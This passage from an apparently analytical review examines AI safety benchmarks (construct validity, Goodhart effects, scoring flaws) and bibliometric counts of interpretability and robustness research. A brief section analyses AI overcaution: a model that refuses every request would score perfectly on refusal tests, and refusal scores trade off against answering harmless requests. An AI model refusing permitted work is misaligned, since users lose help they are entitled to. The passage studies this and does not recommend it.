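This independence comes partly from how the team defined robustness, as accuracy after a change divided by ordinary accuracy. Without the division, accuracy after a change rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy on the wildlife and satellite photographs. These results are compatible with Ren and colleagues', because a raw score can follow capability closely even when the corrected score doesn't. Subtracting group averages is also more useful to a researcher than to a buyer, because a buyer chooses between classifiers trained in different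 ways.

Independence limits what a single summary score can reveal. If five measures vary equally and each pair has correlation $r$, their average accounts for this share of the variation in any one of them:

$$\frac{1+4r}{5}$$

If the five measures are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), their average explains only 20% of the variance in each, so it reveals little about a classifier's resistance to attack. With $r = 0.68$, the typical correlation between Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks, the share is 74%. An average therefore summarizes capability much better than reliability. Adapting large pretrained networks raised Corso's combined score by about 0.08, but a rise of 0.4 in one measure and none in the other four would have the same effect. On the tissue images, the adapted networks gained less because they resisted attacks poorly.

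*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed language models' safety scores on eight benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

A composite of unrelated measures can still be useful if it has a clear purpose. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. Doctors use it to judge a newborn's condition, and they can check whether it helps. A combined reliability score needs a similar purpose to justify its weights, such as predicting how often a system fails in a particular job.

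### Does a benchmark measure what its name promises?

Correlation with capability is one kind of evidence about construct validity, or how well a test measures the property it is named after. Desai and colleagues looked for two other kinds by checking whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models similarly and whether benchmarks of different concepts agree less. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems.

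Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as with benchmarks of their own kind, so the two labels may not measure separate abilities. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than whether they shared a concept. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, which is some evidence that these patterns aren't specific to one generation of models.

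BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy scores can also reflect how well a model reasons. One ambiguous question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had earlier found that scores on questions with enough information to answer had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while scores on ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37.

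Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build such tests. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere:

- 78% defined the property they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested;
- 27% chose at least some test items because they were easy to obtain;
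- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models;
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences.

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define the property being measured and its parts, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, state the limits of reused data, check for contamination, report uncertainty, analyse the errors, and justify the link between the score and the property. They illustrate unrepresentative items with a mathematics exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it wouldn't predict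 how well a model handles larger numbers.

They also apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

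### Raising a score without improving the property

This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, which Ren and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It can happen without cheating. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on 100 attacks, and every version would resist 60% of attacks in the long run. Luck makes the scores vary by about 5 points either way, and if the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 69% on average. If the team publishes that version, it will resist only about 60 of 100 new attacks. Bean and colleagues warn that a whole field can overfit a popular benchmark in the same way, by keeping whichever methods happen to suit it. This doesn't always happen. The ranking of ImageNet classifiers barely changed when Recht and colleagues collected new photographs to test them on.

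A scoring rule can also reward behaviour that nobody wants. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a proportion π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Labeling every record positive gives an F1 of 0.69 when the proportion of positive records, π, is 0.527. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The same constant answer scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

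In other cases the property does improve, but at the expense of another. A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test of refusing harmful ones, but it would be useless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off, in which models that did well on two tests of harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer who uses only tests of harmful requests could mistake a general tendency to refuse for a better ability to recognise harm.

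Ren and colleagues recommend benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability, but this remedy could fail in the same way if low correlation became a target. Random noise weakens any correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in a benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, the edge of what they call low. A designer could therefore make a benchmark look independent of capability by making it shorter and noisier. To rule this out, researchers can split the test items into two halves and check that both rank the models in nearly the same order.

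## How has research effort moved between the three areas?

Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to spend less effort on properties that improve anyway as models become more capable. Estimates of where researchers spend their effort now depend on how the people counting define each area. The available counts all show that research on interpretability and robustness has grown greatly since about 2017, but they differ on which has grown faster and barely cover reliability.

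### What can be counted

Most measures of research effort over time count papers, because databases of papers are easy to search. A count gives a student's paper the same weight as one from a large company team. It can also leave out work that researchers publish only as blog posts, which includes much recent interpretability research. Citations show which papers other researchers use, but older papers have had more time to collect them. Staff numbers and budgets would measure effort more directly, but they are hard to divide by topic, since one person or grant may cover several.

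People who count papers also need a way to sort them by topic. They can search titles and abstracts for keywords, which is simple but misses papers that use other words and picks up irrelevant ones, such as papers on food security in a search for "security". They can group papers that cite one another into clusters and work out what each cluster is about. Or they can write a definition and have a trained classifier or a language model apply it to each abstract.

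### The early counts from CSET

Toner and Acharya (2022), of the Georgetown research centre CSET, combined keywords with citation clusters in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They defined robustness research as work on systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances, whether because of an attack or an unfamiliar setting. They defined interpretability research as work that helps people understand the inner workings of models. Their third area was reward learning rather than reliability. In reward learning, a system learns what its objective should be, for instance by watching a person, instead of receiving a fixed one.

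They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles, they kept 13. They then checked a random sample of papers from each and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% seemed relevant. That left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
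| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | about 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | about 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | about 2,500 to 2,900 |

The last column multiplies each cluster's size by the share of its papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. Reward learning has a range because the brief prints two different shares for two of its clusters. The shares are uncertain by about 10 percentage points, but robustness stays ahead of interpretability even if its share is too high and interpretability's is too low by that much.

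The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s, while reward learning started with more papers and grew more steadily. The United States led in all three areas. Chinese output grew quickly in robustness but lagged far behind in interpretability. Together the eight clusters held about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters.

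Toner and Acharya found that adversarial examples dominated robustness research, but their search probably exaggerated that dominance. For interpretability they searched for every word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". For robustness they searched for terms such as "adversarial example" and "fail-safe", but not for "robustness" itself, and they left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it in so many areas of machine learning. They also excluded a cluster on language processing because only about 16% of its papers seemed relevant. Some of those papers studied how neural networks represent language, a topic close to today's research on the internals of language models.

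A year later, Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, searched for 13 terms from NIST's risk framework. They found at least one in 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14% of the total. They then counted the clusters in which each term appeared:

| Term | Clusters containing it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 |
| Robustness | 8,758 |
| Interpretability | 4,070 |
| Explainability | 1,802 |

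Toney and Probasco concluded that researchers across AI want their systems to be reliable and robust, whereas interpretability is more of a research subject in its own right. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because a common word will appear in more clusters than a rare one regardless of how it is distributed. The search also counted "reliable", which authors can apply to almost any method. Better evidence comes from the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the 13 terms. Reliability was among the most common terms overall, but it was the leading term in at most one of these clusters.

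Keyword counts can overstate growth because authors' vocabulary also changed. Between about 2017 and 2021, the share of papers using one of the 13 terms rose from 25% to 57% in the main cluster on adversarial attacks, and from 42% to 63% in the one on explainable AI. If the adversarial-attacks cluster had published a constant 1,000 papers a year, a keyword search would still have shown an increase from 250 papers to 570.

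Neither interpretability nor robustness had a clear lead in citations. Within the 18 clusters, the paper that introduced the LIME explanation method had the most citations, with 4,364, and a paper on evaluating the robustness of neural networks came second with 4,139.

### The 2026 conference count

In 2026, researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Based on its title and abstract, the model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI (XAI); ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The AI safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

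The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 topics. The six largest were:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is the clearest evidence of a shift between the two areas, but it depends on how the team divided the topics. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so it also measures robustness. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together have 584 papers, still fewer than interpretability. Adding safeguards, many of which presumably protect models against attack, brings the total to 783, more than interpretability.

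The count can't show how research on reliability has changed, because reliability belongs to a class outside AI safety. That class also includes much research on explanations, so 657 is not the number of interpretability papers at these conferences. None of the 17 topics covers ordinary distribution shift. The team describes the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes as fuzzy.

The 2026 data also lack NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This affects the number of papers more than the share, since the three conferences have had similar shares. Even without NeurIPS, the number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026. Their share grew less, about 25-fold, because the conferences now accept far more papers of every kind.

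### A second series with a different winner

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, including the same three. It sorts them by keyword into four topics, two of which are close to robustness and interpretability. The figures are paper counts, and a paper can count towards both of these topics.

| Topic | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
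|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Transparency and explainability | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |

Here too, the interpretability side moved ahead in 2023, but it led for only one year. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers on security and safety more than doubled, while the number on transparency and explainability rose only 3%.

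The keyword lists explain some of the disagreement. Stanford HAI searches for "red teaming", "attacks" and "safety" under a single heading, while the 2026 conference count spreads such work over several topics. Stanford HAI's transparency list includes "causality" and "auditing" as well as "interpretability". "Robustness" and "reliability" are on none of the lists, so a paper on classifiers' performance at new hospitals would count only if it used a listed word. People check the papers found with the most ambiguous keywords, and a language model checks the rest, but neither check can recover a paper that the search missed.

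The two series also show different overall trends. Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019, while the conference count shows safety rising from almost nothing to 8.3%. The recent figures are similar only by coincidence, since Stanford HAI includes fairness and privacy papers, which the conference count excludes. For 2019, Stanford HAI counted 162 papers on security and safety at its six conferences, while the conference count includes only nine safety papers from three of them. Research on adversarial examples was already booming by then, so the language model probably classified most of it as outside AI safety, a class meant for frontier systems and misalignment. If so, the 25-fold rise mainly reflects growing interest in the risks of advanced AI and is a weaker measure of growth in robustness research.

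Year-to-year changes in Stanford HAI's shares also call for some caution. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the share of responsible AI papers fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. Researchers' interests are unlikely to have changed so much in opposite directions at two such similar conferences.

### How much depends on the definition?

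The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, trained a classifier to recognise AI safety articles under a very broad definition, which ETO wrote itself because no authoritative one exists. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. The table compares the shares of AI research that each method gives.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
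|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Eight clusters on three topics | 0.8% |
| ETO | Articles that fit a broad definition of safety, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| 2026 conference count | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI papers at four general conferences, 2025 | about 8% |
| Toney and Probasco | Papers with any of 13 terms, 2010–2021 | 14% |

The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from comparing leading conferences with the whole literature, but the definitions clearly matter too. Two definitions can also give nearly the same total while covering different research. For example, ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports 29,858 articles over five years in Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters, and about 30,000 under its own definition of safety.

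A definition can also change which topic ranks first. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed and all found by November 2023, by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels and corrupted inputs, which is robustness to ordinary change. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included interpretability methods. Adversarial attacks ranked sixth of eight. The main search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it matched papers on robustness automatically but papers on interpretability only if they also used one of those words. They added 117 candidate papers by following citations, which would have partly corrected this.

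### A smaller share is not a smaller field

Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, but research on attacks could still have been growing, only more slowly. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* and *AI safety* give the growth in articles by country between 2019 and 2024, from which the last column is calculated.

| Country | Adversarial machine learning | AI safety | Adversarial articles per safety article |
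|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −9% | +66% | −45% |
| China | +105% | +365% | −56% |
| Germany | −13% | +139% | −64% |
| India | +395% | +1,481% | −69% |

The number of articles on adversarial machine learning grew in eight of the ten leading countries, which is evidence against a worldwide decline. It fell in the United States and Germany. In China it doubled, but safety research grew even faster, so the ratio of adversarial machine learning articles to safety articles fell further than in the United States. A larger fall in the ratio therefore doesn't mean that researchers turned away from adversarial machine learning more sharply. The two topics probably overlap, and the safety articles cover much more than interpretability.

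ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that the number of articles on AI safety as a whole rose by 315% between 2017 and 2022, to just over four times the 2017 figure. All AI research more than doubled over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share of it also rose, but to at most about twice its 2017 level.

### Did language models cause the shift?

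The most likely cause of this shift is the move from image classifiers to language models. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%. The timing fits this explanation, since interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023 and safety's share of conference papers rose especially quickly between 2023 and 2024.

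Some of the apparent move away from adversarial robustness may just be a change of name. Researchers who attack language models often call their work jailbreaking or red-teaming, perhaps because the exact limits on pixel changes and the public leaderboard used in research on image attacks don't carry over easily to text. The fast growth of Stanford HAI's broader security category supports this explanation.

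The classification alone might produce a similar effect. A language model that sorts papers by their relevance to frontier AI could put a study of an image classifier's internals under explainable AI and a similar study of a chatbot under safety. Interpretability research would then seem to grow as researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots, even if they did no more of it. The evidence so far is mostly that the dates coincide, and sorting each year's papers by model type as well as topic would help separate these explanations.

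### Other possible causes

Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law encouraged interpretability research. Some lawyers read provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, as a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In Toner and Acharya's clusters, the EU came a close second to the United States in interpretability. But it also came second in reward learning, which the GDPR gives researchers no particular reason to study, so Europe's position may have other causes. The GDPR also can't easily explain a change at international conferences seven years after its adoption.

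The dates don't fit well with the idea that researchers gave up on adversarial robustness because progress had stalled. The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs was still improving in 2024, a year after interpretability had moved ahead in research effort.

Changes in where researchers work could also have affected the balance between areas, since Chinese researchers have published relatively more on attacks. In Stanford HAI's data, China's responsible AI papers rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while those from the United States fell from 788 to 394. But the biggest jump in security papers, from 276 to 521, came in 2024, before China's rise. The two countries also switched places so abruptly that a change in how papers were matched to countries may have contributed.

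### Funders, laboratories and companies

In the 2026 conference count, about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had links to names on a list of safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51.

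These organisations publish more safety papers every year, but other researchers have increased their output faster. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the team could retrieve (16%) were. The team thinks it missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to explain the fall. Direct support from specialist funders therefore can't account for most of the growth, though funders may have influenced what other people chose to study. The figures cover safety as a whole, so they don't show whether money or staff moved from robustness to interpretability. The changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic came too late to explain a shift in 2023.

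Demand from companies doesn't explain it well either. In a McKinsey survey reproduced by Stanford HAI, the share of organisations that considered explainability a relevant risk fell from 40% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, while the share concerned about inaccuracy rose from 60% to 74%. A separate survey in Stanford HAI's previous report found that concern about reliability, including output errors and hallucinations, had risen from 45% to 59% in a year. Companies are thus paying more attention to reliability, which the paper counts hardly measure. Their spending is harder to trace. Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, but that spending covers everything from legal advice to new technical systems.
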